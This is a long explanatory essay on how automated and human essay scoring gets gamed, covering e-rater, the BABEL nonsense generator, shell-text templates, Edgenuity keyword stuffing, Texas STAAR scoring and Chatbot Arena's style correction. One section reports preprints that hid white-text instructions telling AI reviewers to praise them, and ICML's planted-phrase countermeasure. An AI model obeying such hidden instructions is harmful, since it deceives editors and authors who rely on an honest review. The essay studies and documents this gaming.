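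ETS responded by flagging suspect essays. Powers and colleagues (2014) say that later versions of e-rater detect this kind of repetition and send the essay straight to human raters. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) tested a set of flags for repetition, irrelevance, unusual length and an excessive number of problems. The flags caught 96% of the essays that human raters had scored 0 on one GRE task and 93% on the other, while sending only about 1% and 3% of all essays for a second human reading. But essays that people score 0 are usually very poor work, not skilled attempts to fool the engine, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the flags catch such attempts. *Overview of Automated Scoring for the GRE® General Test*, a chapter in a 2014 ETS compendium, claims that ETS had by then changed or removed most of the mechanisms that allowed people to fool the early version.

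### Reversed facts and reversed sentences

In 2001, Tim McGee, who administered a college writing programme, tried a different kind of engine, the Intelligent Essay Assessor. It uses latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that summarises which words tend to occur together in documents, to assess whether an essay has the vocabulary of someone who knows the subject. The company behind the engine advertised that it "measures factual knowledge based on semantic content".

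For *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor*, McGee altered three sample essays from the company's demonstration page and resubmitted them. The first, an explanation of the heart and circulation, had scored 4 out of 5. He reversed the order of its thirteen sentences, so that it opened with blood leaving the heart for the rest of the body and the cycle beginning again. It still scored 4. Next he took an essay on the Great Depression that had scored 5 and reversed its facts throughout. In the new version, the stock market crashed in 1938, and Roosevelt was a radical instead of a moderate and wanted to end foreign markets for American goods. The essay still scored 5, and its marks for content, style and mechanics did not change.

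For the third trial, McGee scrambled an answer about brain damage and language until it was nonsense. The patient's speech centre, for example, was now "on the far left wing". The content mark dropped from 7 to 6 out of 10, but the mark for mechanics rose from 6 to 7, and the overall score stayed at 7. He repeated the trials four years later and got the same results.

McGee tested only three essays and chose the changes himself. However, he submitted each essay before and after one kind of change, so each comparison isolates the effect of that change. The results suggest that sentence order and factual accuracy, which matter a great deal to a teacher, had little or no effect on the score. In Messick's terms, this is construct under-representation. None of McGee's changes raised the overall score. A student who had memorised the right terms for the heart without understanding how blood flows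 might well benefit from the same weakness, but McGee didn't test that.

### A program that writes nonsense

By his own account, Perelman's early attempts to fool engines were unsystematic. Klapheke describes one of them in *’Tis hard to say, if greater Want of Skill*, an essay about the cost of college that Perelman wrote by hand. The essay was full of factual errors and bad grammar, and e-rater gave it the top score of 6. Defenders of automated scoring replied that an expert writer could fool the machines but a student could not.

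Perelman writes in *BABEL Generator* that he decided to answer them with something less intelligent than any student, another computer program. In 2014 he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel and Damien Jiang from MIT and Milo Beckman from Harvard, wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. They met once a week and finished in four weeks. The user enters one to three keywords, and the program builds about 500 words of grammatical-looking text around them. The team based the design largely on the features in Attali and Burstein's paper, so the text has long words, rare words and paragraphs with connecting phrases. A typical sentence reads, "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession."

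The team tried BABEL on the four engines it could access: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of IntelliMetric called My Access, and EASE, which MIT had developed for the online course provider edX. Perelman reports high scores from all four but gives detailed results only for e-rater. He could not test the Intelligent Essay Assessor because an executive at its owner, Pearson, had refused him access in 2012. He says ETS would let him use e-rater for research only if it could review his publications and make him remove references to the company. Instead, he paid for practice tests on ScoreItNow, a website where people preparing for the GRE could get an e-rater score.

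The site scored 38 BABEL essays. Sixteen received a 6, eighteen a 5 and four a 4. For essays longer than about 500 words, Perelman generated two texts from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. The scores rise with length:

| Length of BABEL essay | Number of essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 558 words | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 |
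| 621 to 946 words | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 955 to 998 words | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 5.7 |

The table is good evidence that e-rater rewarded length itself, even though Perelman did not assign the lengths at random and the essays answered different questions. None of the essays meant anything, so the extra words could not have added ideas or arguments. One further essay, at 1,071 words, was over the 1,000-word limit and got no score. ETS had raised the limit from 800 words because many honest essays between 800 and 1,000 words were excellent. On one task, 74% of them got the top mark. The change was fair to fluent writers, but it also left more room for padding.

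In 2019, journalists at Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, submitted two BABEL essays of their own to ScoreItNow. *Flawed algorithms are grading millions of students' essays* reports that both received a 4, with a comment that they showed "competent examination of the argument". Most of Perelman's essays had scored higher, but four of his five shortest had also received a 4. If Motherboard used BABEL's standard length of about 500 words, its result matches the older ones and would not suggest that ETS had improved the engine.

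### ETS's detector and Perelman's reply

ETS had published its own study of BABEL the year before. Cahill and colleagues generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 questions from three exams for graduate study, teacher training and English proficiency. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5, and none set off its existing flags. The 2016 version, which had new features including one for discourse coherence, lowered many scores to 3 on some tasks but didn't change the scores on a task in which candidates compare two sources.

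To detect these essays, the researchers used the measurements e-rater already made for scoring to train a random forest, which classifies each essay by combining the results of many decision trees. They trained it on 165,070 essays, slightly more than half of them from BABEL, and tested it on another 41,260. It classified every one correctly. The genuine essays had similar e-rater scores to the nonsense, so the detector couldn't have told them apart by score alone.

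The BABEL essays were easy to detect because the rare words that helped raise their scores also set them apart. The researchers compared the two groups on each feature with a statistic that runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap. The feature for sophisticated vocabulary reached 1.00 on all five tasks. A weighted sum with a positive weight on rare words keeps adding points as the words get rarer, whereas a decision tree can flag any value beyond a certain threshold.

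A detector also has to avoid flagging honest candidates. Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 essays from real exams, and it flagged 90, about one in 4,800. (The figure of 76 in the study's abstract covers only one task.) Human raters had given 58 of the 90 a zero or no score, 31 a score of 1 and one a score of 2. This suggests that the detector is very unlikely to flag a competent writer's essay.

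The researchers reproduce one flagged essay, a badly misspelled summary about flatworms. Its writer calls the reading passage "the perusing entry" and says the worm has no "characteristic predators", apparently after replacing "reading" and "natural" with synonyms. If so, somebody in a real exam tried a crude version of BABEL's method, and it did not help with the human rater.

The perfect test result applies only to BABEL, which produced the nonsense for both training and testing. The study doesn't give a miss rate for other kinds of nonsense. The researchers expect that an essay with a few meaningless passages among sensible ones would be harder to identify, so they also tried a more general measure called lexical cohesion, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL essays had lower averages than honest essays on every task. The two groups overlapped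 little on four tasks but considerably on the task about comparing sources, where the averages were 0.093 for BABEL essays and 0.103 for honest ones.

Perelman replied that the detector addressed a problem that didn't exist, since nobody can run BABEL in an exam hall. He had built it to expose the engine's weaknesses, not to help candidates. He thought a detector for BABEL text would almost certainly miss a student who had learned to pad sentences and memorise long words. He also noted that the 2016 engine still gave most of the nonsense essays a 3, 4 or 5, and he expected the scores would have been higher if ETS had doubled the essays' length, as he had.

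Cahill and colleagues agree with more of this than the tone of the exchange suggests. They too write that no student is likely to produce such text in an exam, and they call for features that capture more of what good writing involves. But they dispute that BABEL's success shows automated scoring doesn't work.

### What a nonsense essay proves

McGee reports that around 2001, ETS representatives admitted that people could design essays to trick the engine, but held that a fair test should use "good faith efforts", the kind of essays real students would submit. This standard assumes good faith, so it doesn't address the "defensive" objection, which is about candidates who don't write in good faith.

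Perelman goes too far in the other direction when he writes that BABEL provides evidence that automated scoring "fails to measure any reasonable formulation of the writing construct". BABEL proves that an essay can get a 6 from e-rater without meaning anything, so the score alone doesn't guarantee that an essay makes sense. This is a gap in what the score measures even if no candidate ever writes nonsense, but it doesn't imply that the scores of honest candidates are wrong.

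The 2000 study of 1,700 students compared GRE marks with other signs of writing ability, which allows a rough check on e-rater. Trained raters' grades for the students' coursework correlated at 0.24 with e-rater's marks and at 0.31 with a single human reader's. For grades in courses with a lot of writing, the correlations were 0.27 for e-rater and 0.29 for the human reader. Neither kind of mark is a strong predictor, and e-rater's is somewhat weaker, but its correlations would not be this close to the human reader's if its marks had nothing to do with writing ability.

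BABEL therefore shows that the score is incomplete and that a program can beat it. Whether the score is also invalid in practice depends partly on how well the tricks work for people. Length is the easiest trick to copy, since any candidate who types fast can pad. Long rare words are harder to use, because a candidate has to memorise them and fit them into sentences under time pressure. ETS's own word-substitution test found only a modest gain, although, as Perelman objects, it replaced at most 5% of the words. In their exchange over BABEL, neither side reports an experiment that coached ordinary students in these methods and compared their e-rater scores with human marks. The 27 writers of 2001 come closest to such a test, but most of them were far from ordinary candidates.

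How an exam uses the score also matters. The abstract of *Stumping E-Rater* warns only against using e-rater as the sole scorer in high-stakes tests. In the GRE procedure that Ramineni and colleagues describe, a human reader gives the mark and e-rater only checks it. If the two scores differ by more than half a point, a second person reads the essay, and the candidate gets the average of the two human marks. A BABEL essay that got a 6 from e-rater and a 1 from a reader would therefore go to a second reader and fail. Perelman quotes a later description from ETS's website, in which e-rater's score is averaged with the human one, but only if the two closely agree.

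Other tests have less protection. *Smart Students, Dumb Algorithms*, a newsletter article about the Motherboard investigation, reports that at least 21 American states used software to grade essays in standardised school tests. In 18 of them, people checked only a small, random percentage of the essays, so a nonsense or padded one would usually escape human review. In a 2020 interview about GRE scoring for Marketplace's *Automated test grading has moved way past Scantron bubble sheets*, Oranje, a representative of the test maker, conceded that if a system is "that easily gameable, it's obviously not a very good system", but added that its purpose also matters.

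### How many candidates would try

How much a trick damages an exam depends on how many candidates try it, how often it works and how many marks it adds. Challenge studies provide evidence on the last two but not the first, because every participant is trying to fool the engine.

Volunteers also differ from candidates in ways that could bias the result in either direction. They had nothing to lose, so they could submit absurd essays that a candidate would not dare to. But they had little reason to practise, and they did not see their scores before trying again. A coaching school with thousands of pupils has the motive and the feedback to find better tricks than the study's 27 volunteers did.

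The scan of 434,656 exam essays, the closest thing to a count in this dispute, suggests that text resembling BABEL's is very rare in real exams and that human raters mark it down when it occurs. But the detector searched for bizarre vocabulary, so it would probably miss padded essays in normal English and the memorised "shell text" that ETS researchers suspected in some GRE answers. Both are much easier for a candidate to produce than BABEL-like text.

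## Gaming in live exams and other working systems

The best-documented case of suspected gaming in a live exam involves shell text. On the GRE's issue task, in which candidates argue a position on a general question, e-rater gave essays from mainland China an average of 3.74, while human readers gave them 3.29. The figures come from *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS's own studies. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) calls the gap especially puzzling because no similar gap appeared in other Asian countries, or even in Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland.

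Another ETS team found a gap of the same size. For *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups*, Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2014) sampled 1,000 answers to each of 101 issue questions from July 2009 to February 2010. The averages for five places in Asia, by location of the test centre, were:

| Test centre | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Gap | Spread of human marks (standard deviation) |
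|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.45 | 0.58 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.07 | 0.78 |
| Japan | 303 | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 | 0.76 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.03 | 0.73 |
| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.03 | 0.72 |

The gap for mainland China is 0.68 standard deviations, while ETS accepts a group difference of up to 0.10. The gap would not have been visible in overall agreement figures, because mainland China supplied about 4% of the essays and so the gap moved the overall average by less than 0.02 of a point. It might not show up in a correlation calculated within China either, since adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

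### Long essays with many errors

Candidates in mainland China wrote longer issue essays than the average candidate. They made more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, but did better on e-rater's measures of organisation and vocabulary. Human readers gave them lower marks than average. The extra length did not reflect higher quality in this group, but e-rater's weights came mostly from essays by other people, whose longer essays were usually better.

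Five expert readers then rescored essays on which e-rater and the original reader had disagreed most. These were 90 issue essays from China and 313 essays from China, Taiwan and the African American group on the argument task, in which candidates criticise a piece of reasoning. The researchers concluded from this review that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, overvalued length and occasionally undervalued content.

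Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, offer an explanation for why human and e-rater scores differ. The human readers appeared to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an engine gives organisation a weight of 0.5, vocabulary 0.2 and accuracy 0.3. An essay is 1.5 standard deviations above average on organisation, 1 above on vocabulary and 2 below on accuracy. Its total is

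0.5 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.35

and the engine rates it above average. A reader who won't give more than a 3 to an essay full of errors stops at 3, however well organised the essay is. E-rater's additive aggregation lets a writer make up for weak grammar with more structure and more words. The readers' rules, if they really worked this way, were closer to conjunctive aggregation.

The table offers some indirect support for a cap, since human marks for mainland China had the narrowest spread and a cap would bunch marks just below it. But the marks would also bunch if the essays were more alike. The direct evidence is limited because the experts saw only the most extreme disagreements, which may not resemble ordinary essays. Ramineni and Williamson present their account as a hypothesis and leave open whether e-rater, the readers or both were at fault.

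### Does shell text explain the gap?

Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that the gap between e-rater and human scores came from coaching schools in mainland China that have pupils memorise large chunks of generic, grammatical text. E-rater would reward the correct sentences, but a human reader would notice that they had little to do with the question. They pointed out that the gap was smaller on the argument task, where memorised text is harder to fit in.

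Readers in the 2018 study found shell text and wording copied from the question throughout the essays from China, "particularly for argument", according to a passage quoted on TOEFL Resources, a tutor's blog. Some answers contained three paragraphs of it, with few ideas and poor language. If shell text were the main cause of the gap, the task with more of it would probably have the larger gap. The readers saw a small, unusual set of essays, so their findings don't refute the coaching-school explanation, but they do remove much of the support that the argument task gave it.

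ETS also tested whether shell text changed candidates' marks. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) ran a program that detects shell text on more than 200,000 GRE essays and checked its results against the judgments of two scoring experts. They then used the program to choose essays for rescoring. The rescored essays got lower marks than they had the first time, so the original scoring had been lenient, but the researchers found no evidence that shell text had affected it.

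But people gave those original marks, so the study is evidence that shell text didn't fool human readers and does not settle the claim about e-rater. The 2018 report says only that e-rater "may be overscoring" essays with a lot of shell text. A better test would be to remove the shell text from a sample of essays, rescore them with e-rater and measure how much of the 0.45 disappears.

Several other explanations are possible, but the average scores are evidence against two of them. Chinese as a first language can't explain the gap by itself, because Taiwan doesn't show the same gap. E-rater's tendency to lift weak essays towards the middle of the scale can't explain it by itself either, because human readers gave Korea and Taiwan lower averages than mainland China, and e-rater matched the readers almost exactly in both places.

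Schooling is harder to rule out, because candidates who practised writing long, orderly essays at speed, without memorising any text, would produce the same pattern of strong organisation and frequent errors. A comparison with Taiwan can't separate schooling from coaching, because both its schools and its coaching industry differ from the mainland's. Some of the practice in writing essays would really improve candidates' writing, and e-rater would overrate their essays only because it gives too little weight to errors.

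The readers may also have been too harsh. Bridgeman and colleagues thought that readers might mark an essay down when they recognised memorised text. But readers in the later study said that ETS trains them to treat shell text neutrally and to look for original ideas beyond it. They even praised some candidates for using it cleverly to structure an essay. These are the readers' own accounts, though, and may not match how they actually marked.

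### Who the templates were for

Candidates in China had little to gain from fooling e-rater on the GRE, because it only checked the human mark and a high score from it could at most bring in a second reader. Ramineni and Williamson say that this arrangement prevented the gap from harming candidates' scores. A candidate who understood the rule would have written for the human reader. Some may not have understood it, and memorised paragraphs also appeal for other reasons to people writing in a foreign language under time pressure.

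TOEFL candidates had more reason to consider how the machine would score them. Under an older rule that TOEFL Resources quotes from ETS researchers, the exam averaged e-rater's score with the human one unless they differed by at least 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 5. The tutor calculates that e-rater could therefore raise the writing section score by up to about 2.25 points out of 30. A gap of 1.5 equals 9 points on the 30-point scale, averaging halves that to 4.5, and the essay was one of two writing tasks, which halves it again.

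The same tutor explains how teachers prepare pupils for this. Pupils memorise five or six opening sentences with a gap for the topic, such as a claim that it improves our health, our careers or our creativity, and a sentence of general explanation to follow each one. Using this method in both body paragraphs supplies 15% or 20% of the essay in perfect English. The method is legitimate up to a point, since writers in every language rely on stock phrases. The tutor also says that ETS licensed e-rater to KMF, a Chinese test-preparation website, so pupils there can try out changes and see how the score responds, which the volunteers who tried to stump e-rater in 2001 could not do.

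In the figures the tutor cites, the gap between e-rater and human scores for Chinese candidates was 0.25 standard deviations on the TOEFL, where e-rater's score counted, and 0.60 on the GRE. If pupils had learned to target e-rater, the gap should have been larger on the TOEFL. The comparison is rough because the two exams differ in their tasks, candidates and readers, but the result fits general exam preparation better than targeting of e-rater.

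Gaps between groups also appear where nobody suspects gaming. On the GRE's argument task, e-rater gave African American candidates an average score of about 3.1, while human readers gave them 3.3. The Hechinger Report describes an ETS study in which GPT-4o, a language model, scored 13,121 student essays collected for research. Its scores were almost a point lower than the human raters' on average, and the gap was a further quarter of a point wider for Asian American writers. An engine can misjudge a style of writing, and the average scores look the same whether or not the writers meant to exploit the engine.

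Pupils also write to a formula for human markers. In *Writing to the Rubric* (1999), the education researcher Linda Mabry argued that a scoring rubric standardises the teaching of writing as well as the marking. She wrote that pupils who followed the rubric tended to score higher, but that their writing was "vacuous". Teachers who know that a marker will look for a clear thesis and three supported points teach pupils to supply those, so pupils have little reason to pursue an idea that doesn't fit.

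Mabry's article is a critique, not an experiment, so it doesn't establish how much writing suffered or what the same pupils would have written without a rubric. But it does show that the worry predates the widespread use of scoring engines. Public criteria and high stakes were enough to make the formula worth teaching, even though people did the marking.

### Keyword lists on Edgenuity

A much cruder case became public in September 2020, when many American schools were teaching online. Lazare Simmons, a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles, got 50% on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online-class platform. The mark arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, as Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* recounts from a report in The Verge. His mother, the historian Dana Simmons, concluded that software had marked it. She compared his answers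 with the correct ones, which the platform revealed at the end of each assignment, and guessed that the software was checking for keywords.

From then on, Lazare wrote two full sentences followed by a jumble of every word that might be relevant, and he got 100% on every assignment. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes his mother as saying that he "went from an F to an A+ without learning a thing".

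The company's help pages more or less confirmed her guess. For some questions, an answer with none of the keywords earned 0% and an answer with at least one earned 100%. For others, the mark rose with the number of keywords:

score = 100% × (keywords found / keywords on the list)

Neither rule deducts points for wrong or irrelevant words. A pupil who doesn't know which of twenty terms matter can therefore type all twenty, and the list will never score lower than a thoughtful answer that uses some of them. Even a small penalty for irrelevant words would have made guessing riskier. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* adds that some pupils got a perfect score by copying the question into the answer box, presumably because the question contained the keywords.

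Other pupils had discovered the method on their own. One told The Verge about submitting keywords when "completely clueless" and said this worked more often than not. Another found the keywords online nine times out of ten but didn't use them in every answer, to avoid being noticed.

More than 20,000 schools used Edgenuity's platform, but short answers made up only a small part of the work. Nobody counted how many pupils listed keywords, and the press heard from only a handful. Teachers could review and change any mark. *A Seventh Grader Kicks Edgenuity's Dumb Robograding Butt* (2020), a post on the education blog Curmudgucation, reports that the company told public radio the scores were only meant to guide teachers. Pupils said that teachers rarely seemed to look. If they were right, the automated score was usually the final grade.

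This is the clearest case in which people exploited an explicit formula that counted towards their marks. Doing so took no expertise, only the correct answers and a few tries. But the scoring rule was about as crude as one can be, so the case is better evidence about keyword matching than about explicit formulas in general. Edgenuity's parent company has since moved towards helping teachers mark. Imagine Learning (2025) describes a tool on a newer platform that suggests rubric-based comments on essays for teachers to use.

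### What people still do in large exams

Texas, by contrast, planned to have an automated engine do most of the scoring of written answers on its school test, the STAAR. The state had redesigned the test to include six to seven times more questions that pupils answer in their own words. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the Texas Education Agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year because of the engine. The engine was trained on 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds.

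The Texas scoring engine marks every written answer first, and at least 25% then go to human scorers. The essay rubric gives up to three points for developing and organising ideas and up to two for language. The Texas Education Agency calls this holistic scoring, and the engine has to reproduce it.

Some answers go to a person because the engine's confidence score is low. Others get what the agency calls a condition code. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from a regional service centre for schools, says the codes cover answers that are mostly duplicated text, consist mainly of the reading passage or use off-topic language. These checks should catch a paragraph pasted in several times, which was among the best tricks against the first e-rater. A fluent template with a few words from the question would be harder to catch, because nothing in the list describes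 it.

Flagged answers count towards the 25%, so if the agency keeps to that minimum, more flagged answers mean fewer unflagged ones go to human scorers. An unflagged answer then has at most about a one-in-four chance of reaching a human scorer. On the GRE, human scorers read every essay during the period of the studies above.

The Texas Education Agency's own evaluation, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, concludes that this hybrid scoring is accurate, reliable and fair. Every question met the agency's criteria on a random sample of answers. The engine did poorly on the answers it had flagged for low confidence, which suggests that the flag identified difficult answers. Like other agreement figures, these results provide little evidence about gamed answers.

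The arrangement was still in place in September 2026, when Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that people were reviewing at least a quarter of the scores. In a different part of the test, experts had rescored very short typed answers that the engine never marked, and the changes raised the A–F ratings of nine campuses and five districts. When a few rescored answers can change a school's public grade, teachers as well as pupils have a reason to learn what earns a high score.

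English-language exams have had a more visible problem with templates, and their owners have responded by changing both the scoring and the questions. In August 2025, Pearson added human raters to help score content on several PTE speaking and writing tasks, after previously relying far more on its scoring engine. It warns candidates that answers built on memorised templates can lose marks. In 2023, ETS dropped the TOEFL's general opinion essay, the task the tutor's sentences were designed for. Since January 2026, the writing section has asked candidates to build sentences, write an email and reply to a class discussion. Replying to particular classmates leaves less room for a paragraph about health, but coaching schools will no doubt write templates for emails too.

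### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some peer reviewers, who decide which papers a journal or conference accepts, paste the manuscript into a language model and ask it for a review, sometimes without permission. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. The text was white on a white background or too small to read, so a person would not see it, but a model would receive it with the rest of the paper.

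The hidden instruction is pure gaming, since it adds nothing to the research. It is also an attack on holistic judgement. An engine like e-rater would be almost immune to it, because it would count the hidden sentence as a few more words. A language model can follow the instruction because it interprets what it reads, which is the ability that makes it attractive as a judge. The preprints show that authors tried this, but not whether any of them got a better review as a result.

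One author defended hidden instructions as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. That defence is hard to reconcile with an instruction to praise the paper, because a harmless instruction would catch the same reviewers. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) judged the practice by its intent. In a 2025 statement, they said that hiding an instruction in order to get a favourable review is scientific misconduct, and they compared it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer refuses.

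The next year, ICML's organisers themselves hid harmless text in the submitted papers to lead a language model to include certain phrases in its review. They looked for those phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use a model, and rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the agreement.

Nikkei Asia could find these instructions because the preprints were public and hidden text is easy to search for once somebody thinks to look. It could not check papers sent only to a conference, or detect flattery written into the visible text. Exam boards face the same difficulty with templates. The TOEFL tutor says wealthy pupils can pay a teacher to write sentences for them alone. Software that compares candidates' essays with one another won't recognise text that only one candidate has used. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020), by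 two ETS researchers, describes standardised testing as a game of cat and mouse. The number of cases an exam board detects is therefore a minimum, and it can rise because more people are cheating or because the board has become better at detecting them.

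## How well human holistic judgement resists gaming

Exam boards often treat human readers as the safeguard against gaming. Texas sends people the answers its engine flags, and Pearson added human raters after templates became a problem. This safeguard works against nonsense. In *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, Zhang (2013) recounts that e-rater gave its highest score to a very long trick essay containing 37 repetitions of several paragraphs, while human raters gave it the lowest score possible.

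But most people who want a better mark won't hand in nonsense. Zhang notes that sophisticated words and long memorised passages, which can raise an engine's score, may also influence human raters. A reader who would never pass gibberish may still give extra credit for length or neat handwriting. A writer who gets enough feedback may also learn to mislead readers, which is harder to guard against because readers don't notice anything wrong.

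### Length and the time allowed

Les Perelman, the critic behind BABEL, also studied how closely human marks follow length. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, combined research reports from the College Board, which runs the SAT, with a 2010 study by Milo Beckman and essays from his own assessments at MIT. The less time students had, the more of the variation in their holistic marks length could account for:

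| Time allowed | Share of variance in marks that length predicts | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes, as on the SAT at the time | 40% to 60% | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| One hour | about 20% | about 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |

Perelman argues that when students have 25 minutes to write on a topic they may never have thought about, length becomes the main thing that separates their essays. The link between length and grades weakens when students have more time and know the subject in advance. He cites a study of untimed essays for a first-year psychology course, with a limit of 1,250 words, in which length accounted for only 1.7% of the variance in grades.

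These assessments differed in more than time. A word limit keeps essays close to the same length, and MIT students probably vary less in writing ability than SAT candidates do. Both would weaken the correlation even if readers cared about length just as much. A correlation also doesn't show that readers reward length itself, because fluent writers tend to write essays that are both longer and better. To test whether readers do, researchers would have to pad an essay with empty sentences and give the original and padded versions to different readers.

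Developers fit essay-scoring engines to human marks, so the figures help explain why the engines favour length. Zhang warns that an engine can reproduce the raters' biases along with their good judgement.

### Handwriting and expectations

Researchers have tested handwriting more directly, by changing how an essay looks while keeping its content. *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays From a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Wolfe, Bolton and colleagues, 1993) reviews several such experiments. In a 1976 study by Markham, elementary school teachers and student teachers gave neat papers higher marks than untidy ones, regardless of the quality of the content. Huck and Bounds found in 1972 that only markers with neat handwriting favoured neat essays.

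Markers' expectations of a writer also affect the scores they give. Chase (1979) told some markers that a group of invented students were high achievers and others that they were low achievers. The markers with high expectations scored the same essays more generously, especially when the handwriting was poor. Markers who struggle to read a text apparently rely more on what they already believe about the writer.

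Typing essays removes differences in handwriting, but it can also lower their scores. In a 1990 study, Arnold and colleagues typed out 300 handwritten essays word for word, and trained readers scored the typed copies 0.3 points lower on a six-point scale. The readers said they expected more of typed papers and sympathised more with people who wrote by hand. Powers and colleagues found a similar gap in 1992. Typed essays looked shorter, and poor handwriting had hidden mistakes that were obvious in type. Warning the readers about this and double-spacing the typed essays reduced the gap but didn't remove it.

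In their own experiment, Wolfe and colleagues collected essays from 157 tenth-grade pupils, about half handwritten and half typed, and then copied each essay into the other form. The copies scored about a quarter of a point lower than the originals, whether they were handwritten or typed. A simple preference for handwriting doesn't explain this, because it should have raised the scores of typed essays copied by hand. The researchers had deliberately varied the handwriting, fonts and print quality of the copies, so some may just have looked worse.

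These effects are too small for neat handwriting to earn a bad essay a good mark, but a quarter of a point can matter near a grade boundary. They are also fairly easy to remove, since an exam board can have everyone type and hide candidates' names. The halo effect is harder to remove because it comes from the essay itself, as when a polished opening leads a marker to give the argument that follows more credit.

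### Marking item by item

Separate marks for separate qualities could limit the halo effect and make readers more consistent. Suppose two readers' marks on any one item correlate at 0.5. If five items measure the same quality and the readers' errors on them are independent, their totals correlate at 0.83. But if each reader's overall impression distorts all five marks in the same way, the totals still correlate at only 0.5.

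Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring rubrics in 2007 and concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially if they have a separate score for each criterion, are specific to the task and come with examples or training.

High reliability doesn't imply resistance to gaming, because two readers who both overrate a memorised introduction will agree closely. To compare holistic and itemised marking fairly, researchers would coach some writers to target one and some to target the other, then ask independent experts whether the writing had improved. No published study seems to have done this with human markers.

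The closest evidence comes from *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025), a study in which crowd workers, experts and language models compared AI answers containing deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When the study collected separate verdicts on several dimensions, the language models' evaluations improved significantly, particularly on factual accuracy, but the crowd workers' did not. One plausible explanation is that separate verdicts only help judges who can check each dimension, since someone who doesn't know that a claim is false won't mark it down for accuracy either. The flawed answers weren't written to win the comparisons, so the experiment measured how surface quality affects judges, not how well they resist deliberate gaming.

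### Choosing the better of two scripts

Comparative judgement does without marks. A judge reads two scripts and says which is better, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927, and many systems now use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each script a strength and assumes that the chance of script A beating script B depends only on the difference between their strengths, a and b:

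P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If judges prefer A to B three times out of four, the best estimate of the difference between them is about 1.1. If they prefer B to C equally often, A is about 2.2 above C, and the model predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten, even if no judge ever compares them. Judges don't have to agree on how good a 4 is, so differences in severity, a common problem in ordinary marking, don't affect the estimates.

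The method can be very reliable, but it takes many judgements. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 assessments, San Verhavert and colleagues found that each script needed about 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. For 1,000 essays, a reliability of 0.90 would take 13,000 to 18,500 judgements, since each judgement covers two essays. Tom Bramley showed in 2015 that the reliability figure can be misleadingly high when software chooses each pair based on earlier results.

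There is much less evidence on coaching. Comparative judgement may be harder to coach for, because without a detailed rubric, coaching schools have no list of points to teach. But they can still teach whatever makes a good impression at a glance. The usual reliability checks wouldn't reveal this, because they detect judges who disagree with the others. If every judge favours long scripts, that shared preference makes the results look more reliable.

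### Votes on AI answers

Chatbot Arena applies comparative judgement to AI models, whose developers have strong reasons to study what the judges like. The public website opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Hiding the names guards against the kind of expectation effect that Chase found. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and rescales the strengths so that a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and 17 points about 52%.

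In 2024, the group that ran the site noticed that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group added differences in style to the model:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + c₁ × (difference in length) + c₂ × (difference in formatting)

Formatting covers several features, such as headings, lists and bold text, each with its own coefficient. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes longer ones, which adds 0.25 to its log-odds of winning. It would win about 56% of the votes, and a regression without style terms would rate it 43 points higher. The regression with style terms attributes that advantage to length and gives the two models the same rating.

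The correction moved GPT-4o-mini down the ranking and Claude's models up. Arena found that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting had only secondary effects. Length also dominates the marks for short timed essays.

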